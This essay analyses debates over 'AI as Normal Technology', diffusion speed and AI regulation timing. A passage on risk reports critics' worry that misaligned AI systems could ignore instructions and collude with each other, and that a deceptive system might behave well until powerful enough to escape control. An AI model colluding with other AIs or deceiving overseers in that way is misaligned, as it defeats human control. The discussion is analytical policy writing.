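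Narayanan and Kapoor could instead make the more practical claim that policymakers should spend most of their effort on how people use AI, because they have many ways to influence use and few ways to slow research around the world. That is a sensible argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that the speed of research is unimportant. For misuse, their own account suggests that it matters a great deal.

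### Objections about speed

The most detailed criticism comes from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis model holds meetings, hires specialists and trains its staff, but its doctors can open a chatbot on their phones and type in a treatment plan. Alexander, a doctor himself, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

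Alexander attributes this speed to the technology's generality. Few people could have installed and run the older statistical models on their own, but anyone can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. He also denies that hours of use are a good measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could take a major policy from a chatbot in one session. Although the government denied it, he suspects this happened with the American tariffs of April 2025, because popular chatbots recommended a similar formula.

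In their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander mostly talks past them, and they leave a full answer on speed to later work. But they do discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, though this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think even that use is justified, because an unreliable tool can still catch errors, and they expect malpractice law and professional codes to restrain careless doctors.

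The surveys asked different questions, and the 76% seems to come from a sample of doctors who already used such models, so neither figure establishes how common the practice is. Distinguishing adoption from integration resolves much of the dispute. Alexander's doctors have adopted AI although their hospitals have not integrated it. His examples show that AI can influence important decisions before any institution has approved it, even if integration is as slow as forecast. They don't show that hospitals will reorganise quickly.

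On speed, Alexander also argues that only a few adopters matter much: AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use each model to help build the next. He and his colleagues expect this loop, called recursive self-improvement, to produce superintelligence, which could then help remove the remaining barriers, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, gives the same possibility as the main reason to doubt the normal-technology thesis. Thompson finds the thesis consistent with the economic evidence so far, but notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will cross the threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

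In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main limits on AI lie outside the technology itself, so drug trials and changes in the law would still take time even if a model could redesign itself. They also thought in 2025 that AI research was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved.

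AI companies have since handed a growing share of their own research to their models, which supports Alexander's view of how those companies behave. It remains unclear whether the effects will quickly reach the rest of the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about drug trials still applies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude the military from the April essay, which Alexander regards as a serious gap because he thinks military competition will discourage governments from restraining civilian AI.

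The blogger oliviahelens concedes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But the essay argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology they are adopting. A change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. On this view, AI differs from electricity because it can replace human thought, whereas earlier technologies only assisted it.

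Part of this disagreement is about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI's effects will be small. In the guide, they add that they are only proposing to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The rest is a real dispute over whether the history of electricity is a good precedent for a technology that may eventually do most human work. Evidence about how fast AI is integrated in the 2020s can't settle that dispute.

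### Objections about risk

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for linking catastrophe too closely with AI that escapes human control. For oliviahelens, the most concrete catastrophic risk is biological. It requires only that AI make it easier for a person to design and produce a dangerous pathogen, which could happen while the economy remained almost unchanged.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society should guard against biological weapons by blocking the practical steps an attacker still has to take. In the reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend screening synthetic biology orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

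Governments can use this to decide where to put their defences, but it does not show that those defences will be strong enough. Screening that was adequate when few people had the necessary knowledge may not be enough once many do. In the essay, oliviahelens accepts that the case for resilience may survive the essay's criticisms, so the disagreement is largely over how much danger resilience has to handle.

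Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that resilience can work against AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have AI at least as good as the attackers' AI. Alexander and his colleagues reply that if both sides' systems are misaligned, the systems might ignore their instructions and make a deal with each other. They also question whether wider access makes it easier for a government to respond to shocks. After a terrorist attack, for example, officials could tighten financial sanctions more quickly in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

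The comparison with banks shows an advantage of concentration, but only where concentration is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect answer that capable models will soon resemble the cryptocurrencies whatever governments do. They rely on control to deal with misaligned systems. They argue that a company would not give an AI system important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones, and that other safeguards would limit the damage from a failure. This argument is weakest for a deceptive system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one".

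Narayanan and Kapoor also describe catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. Alexander compares this with early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about. He argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a situation were safe. But Narayanan and Kapoor do favour policies that would help whichever side is right, along with more research and a readiness to change course. The AI Futures Project authors support many of the same policies and describe Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies.

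According to the reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Thompson objects that AI creates risks that even its developers do not foresee, which would justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that other general-purpose technologies also created entirely new kinds of risk. The internet, for example, let malicious software spread around the world by itself, and society dealt with this through better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

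### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about law

These texts contain no claim that legislators can wait. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the April essay that "the slow pace of regulation is a problem", even if diffusion never speeds up. They also acknowledge that adoption might one day be too rapid for regulators to step in in time. They had not yet seen this in tasks where mistakes are serious, and they recommend watching the adoption rate of new applications for signs of it.

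"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most rules should govern how people use AI in particular industries. Many such rules already exist, since a medical device needs approval whether or not it contains AI. The paper says governments "can and must" regulate new uses that become dangerous. For example, new limits on trading followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. Self-driving cars are a more encouraging case, because regulators could revoke a company's licence, and Cruise fell behind after it lost one. Regulation has worked less well for social media, where regulators acted slowly, partly because researchers still disagree about which harms the platforms caused.

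Laws can also help people use AI. A 2000 American law confirmed that electronic signatures were valid, which helped online commerce grow, and clear rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registrations. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that badly drafted laws can instead make AI harder to use. For instance, a law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" would put a program that reads scanned forms in the same category as one that rejects claims.

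The September guide recommends that policymakers react nimbly, which is hard to do without information. Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would provide that information: transparency requirements for developers, compulsory reports when AI causes harm, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They think these measures would help however AI develops. They also support encouraging open-weight releases for now, but more cautiously, because such releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

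In the reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe the "extraordinary" interventions they want governments to avoid. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet appeared, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for instance through an emergency declaration. They do not rule out such measures but want stronger justification for them. A ban on releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would usually meet at least the first two conditions.

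They support this with American history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases show that governments can overreact to a new technology, but they offer little evidence about a capability that could kill thousands of people before anyone could correct the policy.

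Waiting for harm to appear also conflicts with resilience, which requires acting before an attack, often before anyone knows what kind of attack will come. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for spending on defence, and they object mainly to early restrictions on people and companies. Anyone who cites their work to argue that governments can postpone all action until the evidence is clear has therefore misread it.

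Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to warn thousands of hospitals, schools and small businesses about new threats. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the main obstacle is the US federal government's weakness. They say it is not known for doing this kind of work well, because decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened it. Restricting a few AI companies by executive order is much easier, which helps explain its appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience may be forced into the extraordinary measures the two oppose.

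## How arguments change the meaning between premise and conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor keep their forecast about the economy apart from their policy on misuse, but the word "diffusion" makes it easy for others to join the two. This can lead to equivocation, which makes an argument look valid when it isn't. In the textbook example, a feather is light, nothing light is dark, and so no feather is dark. Each premise is true, but only because "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

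### The substitution test

A reader can check whether an argument about AI shifts between meanings of "diffusion" by writing it out in steps and replacing the word with "adoption" throughout. The reader then checks whether each premise is still true and whether the conclusion still follows, and repeats the test with "proliferation" and "integration". If the argument works with the same replacement throughout, its meaning of "diffusion" does not shift. If its premises are true only with different replacements, it needs a further claim to connect them. Authors often supply that claim elsewhere in the text, so a fair reader looks for it before objecting.

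Take the simplest argument for waiting: AI harms people only as it diffuses, diffusion is slow, and so the harm will come slowly.

| Replacement | "AI harms people only as it diffuses" | "Diffusion is slow" |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Largely true of dependence on chatbots; false of an attack that needs only one user | False of the United States, where about three in five working-age adults use generative AI |
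| Proliferation | Largely true of misuse; false of job losses | False of recent hacking capabilities, which spread within months |
| Integration | Largely true of job losses; false of misuse and of dependence | True of most of the economy so far |

The second premise is true only if "diffusion" means integration, but that meaning makes the first premise false for misuse and dependence. The argument is therefore reasonable for jobs, but it gives no reason to expect cyberattacks to come slowly.

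*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, uses two meanings of "diffusion" on consecutive pages. It first describes the normal-technology view, in which AI's effects arrive "through diffusion, adaptation, and institutional redesign over decades". The next page lists among the risks "the diffusion of capabilities to a broader set of less sophisticated actors". Replacing "diffusion" with "proliferation" in the first phrase would turn it into a claim that attackers must wait decades. The Federation does not equivocate, because it specifies each time what is spreading and to whom, and it recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. But a reader who remembers only that diffusion takes decades could easily apply that timescale to the spread of dangerous capabilities.

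The test detects only changes of meaning, so an argument can pass it and still have a false premise. People can make the same change with the terms "spread", "uptake" or AI's "early stages", so the replacements are worth trying on those terms too.

### Slow integration and laws against catastrophe

The law professor Paul Ohm comes closest to arguing that safety laws can wait because integration is slow. His June 2026 review in Jotwell largely endorses Narayanan and Kapoor and summarises their case against dire predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Ohm writes that "much more innovation and diffusion will need to happen" before AGI or its catastrophes can arrive, and that this takes time because it depends on people and institutions. Trying to prevent those catastrophes now, for example through new AI safety laws, "would be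 premature".

Ohm illustrates diffusion with law firms taking up a research tool, which is adoption, but the reasons given for why diffusion is slow mostly concern integration. Neither meaning makes the premise true of every catastrophe. A disaster depends on integration if a power company hands control of its grid to an AI system that later fails, but not if a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen. "Proliferation" fits the terrorist case better, since the capability has to reach someone willing to misuse it, but proliferation is not slow.

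Even if Ohm's premise is only about AGI and not the misuse of present models, the conclusion extends to misuse. Ohm's example of an overly aggressive safety law is the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which covered people using a model to make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure.

The review also contains a bridging argument. Ohm explains that laws written today would aim at the wrong targets, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This is Collingridge's point about early ignorance, and it doesn't depend on the speed of diffusion. It is fairly persuasive about superintelligence, whose form nobody knows, but much less so about hacking, because testers can already measure how well a model attacks a simulated network.

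The AI Futures Project objects to leaving distant risks for later. It points out that people now wish earlier generations had acted sooner on antibiotic resistance, public debt and housing supply. These examples show that delay can do harm, but in each case the remedy was fairly clear in advance, so they don't address the worry that early action might target the wrong thing.

Ohm does not support delay in general. The review says the argument leaves room for laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Ohm also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience, and wants governments to act now on the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

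Separating the argument by type of catastrophe can repair it. Catastrophes that require institutions to hand important decisions to AI will probably take years to become possible, so lawmakers can write rules for each industry as those uses appear. But catastrophes that require only a capable attacker may become possible within months after the necessary AI capability appears. Anyone who wants to delay rules for these catastrophes has to show that a rule written now would target the wrong thing or do more harm than good.

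### Cases for delay that do not need slow diffusion

Many advocates of delay do not mention slow diffusion. A 2025 essay in Lawfare argues that "time is not of the essence" because good policy comes from experience, and early regulation cuts that learning short. It also says that AI's advances are outpacing legislative cycles, which is closer to the pacing problem than to a claim that AI is slow. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a 2025 House hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium because "we need to get it right". Juan Londono of the Cato Institute warns in the Washington Examiner against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". Londono's premise about speed is the opposite of Ohm's, but both oppose heavy regulation now.

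A similar premise can support the opposite conclusion. Richards, a witness before the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025, agreed that AI was still in its early stages and that its harms and benefits were uncertain. Richards concluded that Congress would be reckless to override state AI laws with federal law, because states would be unable to respond to problems nobody yet understood.

Speed is probably not what divides people if those who disagree about it still reach the same conclusion, and those who agree about uncertainty reach opposite ones. The best test of the arguments from learning is how much lawmakers would learn while they wait, and whether they could undo any harm done in the meantime.

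The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* recommends "strategic patience" with AI and cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004, Congress created a "learning period" that limited new safety rules for commercial spaceflight, and the industry grew. But the law mainly held back rules to protect the people on board, who had agreed to the risk. Regulators could still protect people on the ground. The precedent therefore supports patience about risks that AI users knowingly accept more than about risks to everyone else.

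### Many users and transformed institutions

People who think AI is moving fast can make the reverse mistake of treating figures on use as evidence that institutions have changed. An extreme version of the argument is that a billion people use AI, so institutions have already been transformed and it is too late for law.

One example of the premise comes from an "AI Diffusion Report" by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The institute estimated that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI within three years and called it "the fastest-adopted technology in human history", according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*. Despite the report's title, this claim is about adoption. The institute also warned that rapid growth hides basic constraints, such as a lack of electricity and AI's poor performance in less common languages.

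Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project dispute the thesis that advanced AI "will be slow to diffuse" by citing figures on how many people use AI. Besides the doctors and lawyers, they mention a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and another in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also describe AI as "near-trivial to integrate into various workflows".

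Under the substitution test, these figures measure adoption, but they are cited to support a claim about integration. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a contract has added a step to an old way of working. If the chatbot disappeared, the firm could carry on much as it did the year before. That would be harder if the firm had stopped hiring junior lawyers because the chatbot did their work.

The AI Futures Project's bridging argument is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. This can be true where fast adopters take business or power from slow ones. If one firm drafts contracts in half the time and charges half the price, its rivals have to reorganise or lose clients. The argument is weaker for a county's only hospital, and for a court, which has no competitors. Evidence that customers were moving to the firms that had reorganised most would strengthen the argument considerably.

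The final step, that law is too late, is a reconstruction, because the AI Futures Project does not draw this conclusion from its figures. Reaching it requires moving from adoption to integration and then assuming that lawmakers cannot regulate an integrated technology, although they already regulate banks and electricity. Once the meanings are separated, the argument supports a more modest conclusion. Rules on how chatbots treat their users are already late, because so many people have started using them, but rules on which decisions a hospital or an insurer may hand to AI are still early in most places.

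Narayanan has drawn the opposite conclusion about integration from equally limited evidence. In a 2025 interview published by O'Reilly, he took the low use of reasoning models to show that the real bottleneck was "changes to user workflows, learning new skills." Fewer than 7% of even ChatGPT's paying users tried those models on a given day. But use rose later, once the software chose the model automatically, which suggests that some of the delay came from people ignoring a menu. It is hard to infer much about how institutions work from figures on individual use, whether high or low.

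### Spread that is both slow and unstoppable

Opponents of rules for frontier models sometimes seem to contradict themselves. They say that diffusion is slow, so there is no emergency, and also that capabilities will spread anyway, so controls are pointless.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan claim that AI integration is slow and that proliferation is fast. These claims are consistent because they describe different processes. They also explicitly state the bridging argument that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, the urgent priority should be investing in resilience.

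That conclusion is about priorities and is much weaker than the claim that all frontier rules are pointless. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves support some rules for developers, such as transparency requirements. The stronger claim is therefore a reconstruction, though people could easily take it away from a debate about export controls and open weights.

The reconstructed argument passes the substitution test if "proliferation" replaces every mention of spread, but it still fails because frontier rules can do more than contain a capability. For example, a law could require developers to report when a model becomes able to break into hospital networks without help. The report would help hospitals even if every criminal group had a similar model six months later, and it may help more the faster the capability spreads.

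An argument equivocates when it uses the slow process to answer one question and the fast process to answer another. Suppose a senator asks whether AI-assisted hacking is urgent and is told that diffusion takes decades. The senator then asks whether Congress could restrict the models and is told that they will spread within months anyway. The first answer described diffusion among insurance companies, while the second described diffusion among hackers. If both answers had been about hackers, the senator would have been told that the problem is urgent and that restrictions will gain little time, which is an argument for spending money on defences immediately.

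Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of controls to specify where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new model, or limit the movement of researchers between countries? People who call controls useless should be just as specific about which controls they mean. Slowing chip sales, securing model weights against theft and banning open releases have different downsides, and proliferation weakens each to a different degree.

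### Promoting diffusion and opening every model

Governments often want more diffusion because they hope AI will raise productivity. Readers can easily take this as approval of open access to every capability.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, concerns both integration and proliferation. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed it when it appeared on July 24, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following days even though they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. The signatories write that America will win by "diffusing it into the workflows of factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms" and small businesses, which is integration. They also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions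 on open models", which concerns proliferation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in a post saying that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion" (Fortune, 2026). PC Gamer's headline, *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*, presented the post as a defence of open access to AI models in general.

If "diffusion" means integration throughout, the argument is that government should help institutions reorganise around AI, and so should not restrict open models. That conclusion needs further support, since an insurer can also rebuild its claims process around a closed model. If "diffusion" means proliferation throughout, the conclusion follows easily, but the premise becomes that government should help capabilities reach as many actors as possible. Few people would accept that premise if the capabilities included the ability to attack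 a hospital.

The signatories do argue for the connection. They write that open models are cheaper for routine work, and that buyers can adapt them, keep control of their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. Competition should then lower prices and spread the gains. On security, they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models more easily. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

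The points about price and dependence are good reasons to expect open models to speed up integration, but they don't show that integration requires every capability to be open. The letter itself recommends matching "the right model to the right job", and a hospital that wants to summarise patient records doesn't need a model that can take over a computer network. Moonshot's decision to remove security-related training material from the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that developers can partly separate hacking ability from other capabilities, though the filtered model was still good at hacking.

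The security argument needs its own support, because it depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open release. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible when a government can reverse the decision later, but it is harder to justify for published weights, which nobody can recall.

A more careful version would say that government should help institutions integrate AI and should generally avoid restricting open models, because they make integration cheaper. If a model had an unusually dangerous capability, the developer or the government would have to judge before an open release whether it would help defenders more than attackers.

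Huang's use of "diffusion" is hard to classify even with the test. While the Trump administration was considering what to do about its predecessor's export rule, Huang said that the world had changed since the "diffusion rule" and that America needed to "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world", according to PC Gamer's *China is right behind us*. The rule had tried to limit proliferation, while Huang wanted American companies to sell more abroad. Whether such sales lead to adoption or proliferation depends on the buyer. One customer may use the chips it buys to run a chatbot for doctors, and another may use them to train its own model.

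In a statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) made three separate claims: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, open models help researchers examine and improve AI, and export compliance is essential to national security. Senators can assess each claim on its own evidence, which is much harder to do with a single call for diffusion.

Huang also told Axios (2026) that overreacting to what he called science fiction about AI could slow adoption. Slower adoption would be a real drawback of regulation, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. How much adoption slows also depends on the rule. Requiring a license for every business that uses a chatbot would slow it a great deal, while restricting publication of the weights of the strongest hacking models would hardly affect someone drafting a letter at work.

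### When one kind of spread does cause another

An argument may legitimately move from one meaning to another if it gives a reason to think that one process causes the other. Falling prices are the clearest common cause. Morris (2026) reported in Quartz that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, combined near-frontier performance, lower prices and open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI* described it as comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at a third of the cost. Businesses could use it because it was cheap, and anyone with enough hardware could download it, so the same release encouraged adoption and caused proliferation.

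A price cut speeds up some processes more than others. Suppose an insurer would pay $30,000 a year for AI and $300,000 to link its databases, retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures. If the price of AI falls by two-thirds, the insurer's first-year cost falls by only about 6%, from $330,000 to $310,000. For a criminal who needs only the model, the whole cost falls by two-thirds. Cheaper models may therefore enable many more people to attack the insurer while barely changing how soon it reorganises.

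Each causal claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Why it might be true | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices increase adoption | Cost was keeping people or firms away | Use rises after a price cut among people who had no free alternative |
| Falling prices cause proliferation | Cost was keeping actors from the capability | Tests show that the cheaper model has the capability and that its safeguards do not block it |
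| Adoption leads to integration | People who use a tool find better ways to organise their work | Surveys that follow the same firms for years find changes in staffing and procedures after they start using AI |
| Open models speed up integration | Buyers worry less about their data and about depending on one supplier | Firms using open models reorganise sooner than similar firms using closed ones |

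The evidence for the price links is fairly good. The link from adoption to integration is plausible, because an institution can hardly reorganise around a tool nobody there uses, but the timing is uncertain. Most AI-using businesses in the Census data had not changed how they operated, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether or when they will.

The open letter gives reasons for the last link but no comparison between firms. Such a comparison would have to account for engineering skill, since a company with skilled engineers is more likely both to run its own open model and to reorganise successfully.

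### Circular arguments about regulation

An argument from slow integration can be circular even if every word keeps the same meaning throughout, because regulation is one reason integration is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their April 2025 essay, in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, that the limits on AI in high-stakes work are "often enforced through regulation". They mention the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act.

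Critics of regulation agree that it slows technology down. John Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published by the Foundation for Economic Education in October 2026, gives the example of drones. American rules generally require operators to keep a drone within sight unless they get a waiver. The government proposed relaxing this limit in 2025, but the change has yet to take effect. Chisholm thinks drones could otherwise be delivering medicine and inspecting pipelines far more widely.

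Suppose hospitals take ten years to integrate a diagnostic system and spend four of those years getting approval and meeting its conditions. Someone who wants to abolish the approval process cannot cite the ten years as proof that harm will come slowly, because abolishing it would cut the time to six years. It might be even shorter, because some hospitals run tests only to satisfy the regulator.

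Arguments against new rules have the same problem. AI has been slow to arrive in approved medical devices, but that is weak evidence about how fast general chatbots will spread, since a doctor can open one on a phone without anyone having approved it for diagnosis. If existing approval rules caused much of the delay, products that fall outside them may spread much faster.

The legal system's own slowness adds to the problem. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the slowest stage of technological change is adaptation, in which "laws need to adapt" in some cases. If part of the delay is the time law takes to change, it makes little sense to say that the delay gives law plenty of time.

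*The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025) compares hasty rules to sea walls that block the natural flow of water, and warns that such rules could block "the natural pace" of AI innovation. Nobody has observed such a pace in medicine or aviation, because both were extensively regulated before modern AI. The comparison also suggests a reason for caution, because a town's staying dry behind a sea wall does not show that the wall can be safely removed.

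In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, testimony to the congressional Joint Economic Committee, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute comes close to this circular argument but does not make it. He predicts that the frictions that slowed electricity and tractors will also slow AI, and asks which regulatory barriers keep companies from adopting AI even when it is clearly better. Tractors became common in the Wheat Belt in the 1920s but took another 20 years to become common in the Corn Belt, partly because early models suited only some kinds of farming. Rinehart also says electrification gained momentum after 1914–17, when changes in regulation let entrepreneurs experiment. David and Wright give more weight to cheaper power from regional stations. To the extent that Rinehart is right, though, the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how fast a technology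 that faces fewer rules will spread.

Rinehart's case against state AI laws rests on their cost and does not depend on AI diffusing slowly. Colorado first expected to implement its 2024 AI Act within existing budgets. Its estimate rose to nearly $650,000 a year shortly before the law passed, and later to between $2.5 million and $5 million. Rinehart also asked language models to estimate the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. That is roughly the work of one full-time employee, a small expense for the large companies the act covers. The cost could matter much more if dozens of states passed conflicting laws, which is Rinehart's main concern.

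Opponents of regulation can reasonably argue that rules slow AI down too much, or that AI moves slowly enough to leave alone. To argue both at once, they need an estimate of how fast AI would move without the rules they want to remove.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of waiting have a good reply to the charge of circularity. They can propose to keep the laws that already apply to AI and delay only new ones. Existing approval requirements would still slow risky uses, and the risk of lawsuits would still make companies careful. Existing law also needs no legal lead time, because it is already in force.

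Chisholm makes this case in detail. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and laws on negligence, lending, housing and price-fixing apply regardless of the technology used. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, gave a similar list in testimony to a House committee in 2025. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general as saying that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context".

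*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, also argues from principle that the larger danger lies in how lawmakers respond to technology. In a rush to govern something new, they may give up the advantages of long-lasting laws that apply equally to everyone, including people politicians dislike. Chisholm adds the practical advantage that thousands of judges learn from real disputes, while the drafters of a new statute have to guess.

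This reply works well for harms like the one in the Air Canada case. The customer knew about the loss, could identify the company responsible, and could get the money back. It works less well for misuse of an open-weight model. Wire-fraud law covers a criminal who uses AI to clone someone's voice, but enforcing it requires the police to find the criminal, who may live abroad. After a very large disaster, the damages could exceed everything the responsible company owns. Judges who learn from cases also cannot learn about a catastrophe until one has happened.

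Chisholm would accept a law written before any injury occurs if its drafters identify the particular threat, explain what existing law misses and keep the remedy narrow. Supporters of frontier safety laws could accept that standard and argue that the laws meet it for biological weapons or attacks on power grids. The disagreement would then be about particular gaps in the law, and general claims about the speed of diffusion would add very little.

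Using existing laws also differs from leaving them as they are. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that regulators had been applying sector rules to predictive systems in employment, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT. They say that people who see generative AI as a normal technology want to strengthen those rules and the institutions that enforce them. An agency with the authority to act but no engineers may not discover a violation until long after it has begun.

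The most recent objection comes from Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that let them release software on time but make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States has built up a similar regulatory debt by governing new technologies with laws written for other industries and purposes. They say Congress never dealt with the problems of data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, all of which AI now depends on. They want Congress to rework the government's regulatory efforts and create a new expert agency.

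The comparison also partly supports the other side. As Ramzanali and Lenhart acknowledge, it is reasonable to take on some technical debt to get a product that works today. Relying on consumer protection law for a few years may be equally reasonable, provided Congress later fixes what that law handles badly. Their history of the technology industry suggests that Congress often doesn't make such fixes.

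The existing-law reply is also hard to reconcile with some proposals for federal preemption. Many of the protections on these lists, including negligence law and the statutes that the Massachusetts attorney general enforces, are state law. Rinehart recommends only narrow preemption, which could leave them in place. A broad moratorium on state regulation of AI might stop states from applying these laws to AI companies, even though its supporters cite them as the reason no new ones are needed.

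## Comparing each kind of harm with the time a law takes

Whether law has time to adapt depends on two durations, and claims about diffusion supply only one of them. Subtracting the other gives the time to spare:

spare time = (time until the relevant process reaches a harmful level) − (legal lead time)

The relevant process is adoption, proliferation or integration, depending on the harm. To compare the harm with the law, subtract the time until officials can enforce a rule from the time until the harm becomes serious, counting both from the day lawmakers begin work on the rule. If the result is six months, officials can enforce the rule six months before the harm becomes serious. If it is −12 months, people face serious harm for a year without the rule's protection.

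The harmful level depends partly on how much harm a government decides to tolerate, so two governments with the same data could reasonably choose different levels.

### How the starting date changes the answer

For every month that lawmakers wait before starting work, they have one month less to spare, because the harm is closer and the legislative process still takes just as long.

Suppose experts forecast a hacking capability three years before a company first demonstrates it in a closed model. An open-weight model with the same capability appears seven months after the demonstration. The capability counts as reaching the harmful level with that release, because anyone can then download the model. The first serious attack follows three months later. The table compares a law that takes 11 months, as California's law on companion chatbots did, with one that takes 40 months, roughly the time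 the EU AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

| Work on the law starts at | Months until the harmful level | Spare time, 11-month law | Spare time, 40-month law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 43 | 32 | 3 |
| First demonstration | 7 | −4 | −33 |
| Open-weight release | 0 | −11 | −40 |
| First serious attack | −3 | −14 | −43 |

Only counting from the forecast leaves any spare time, even for the faster law. Two people could agree on every date in this example and still disagree about whether there is enough time for a law, because one counts from the forecast and the other from the attack.

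Waiting for the first injury before starting on a law does less damage when a harm builds up slowly. If unfair rejections by hiring software took four years to become common, a law that was started at the first rejections and took 11 months would be in force 37 months before then.

In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can collect it faster. Faster collection lets lawmakers start earlier. For example, a government that tests new models for hacking ability can start work on a law when a model first shows that ability, instead of waiting for crime reports after the first attack.

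### Matching each harm to a process and a rule

| Harm | Process that drives it | Level that matters | Measure to watch | Rule that can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Adoption | Heavy use by many vulnerable people, especially minors | Hours of use among the heaviest users | Duties on companies that run chatbots, such as break reminders and crisis procedures |
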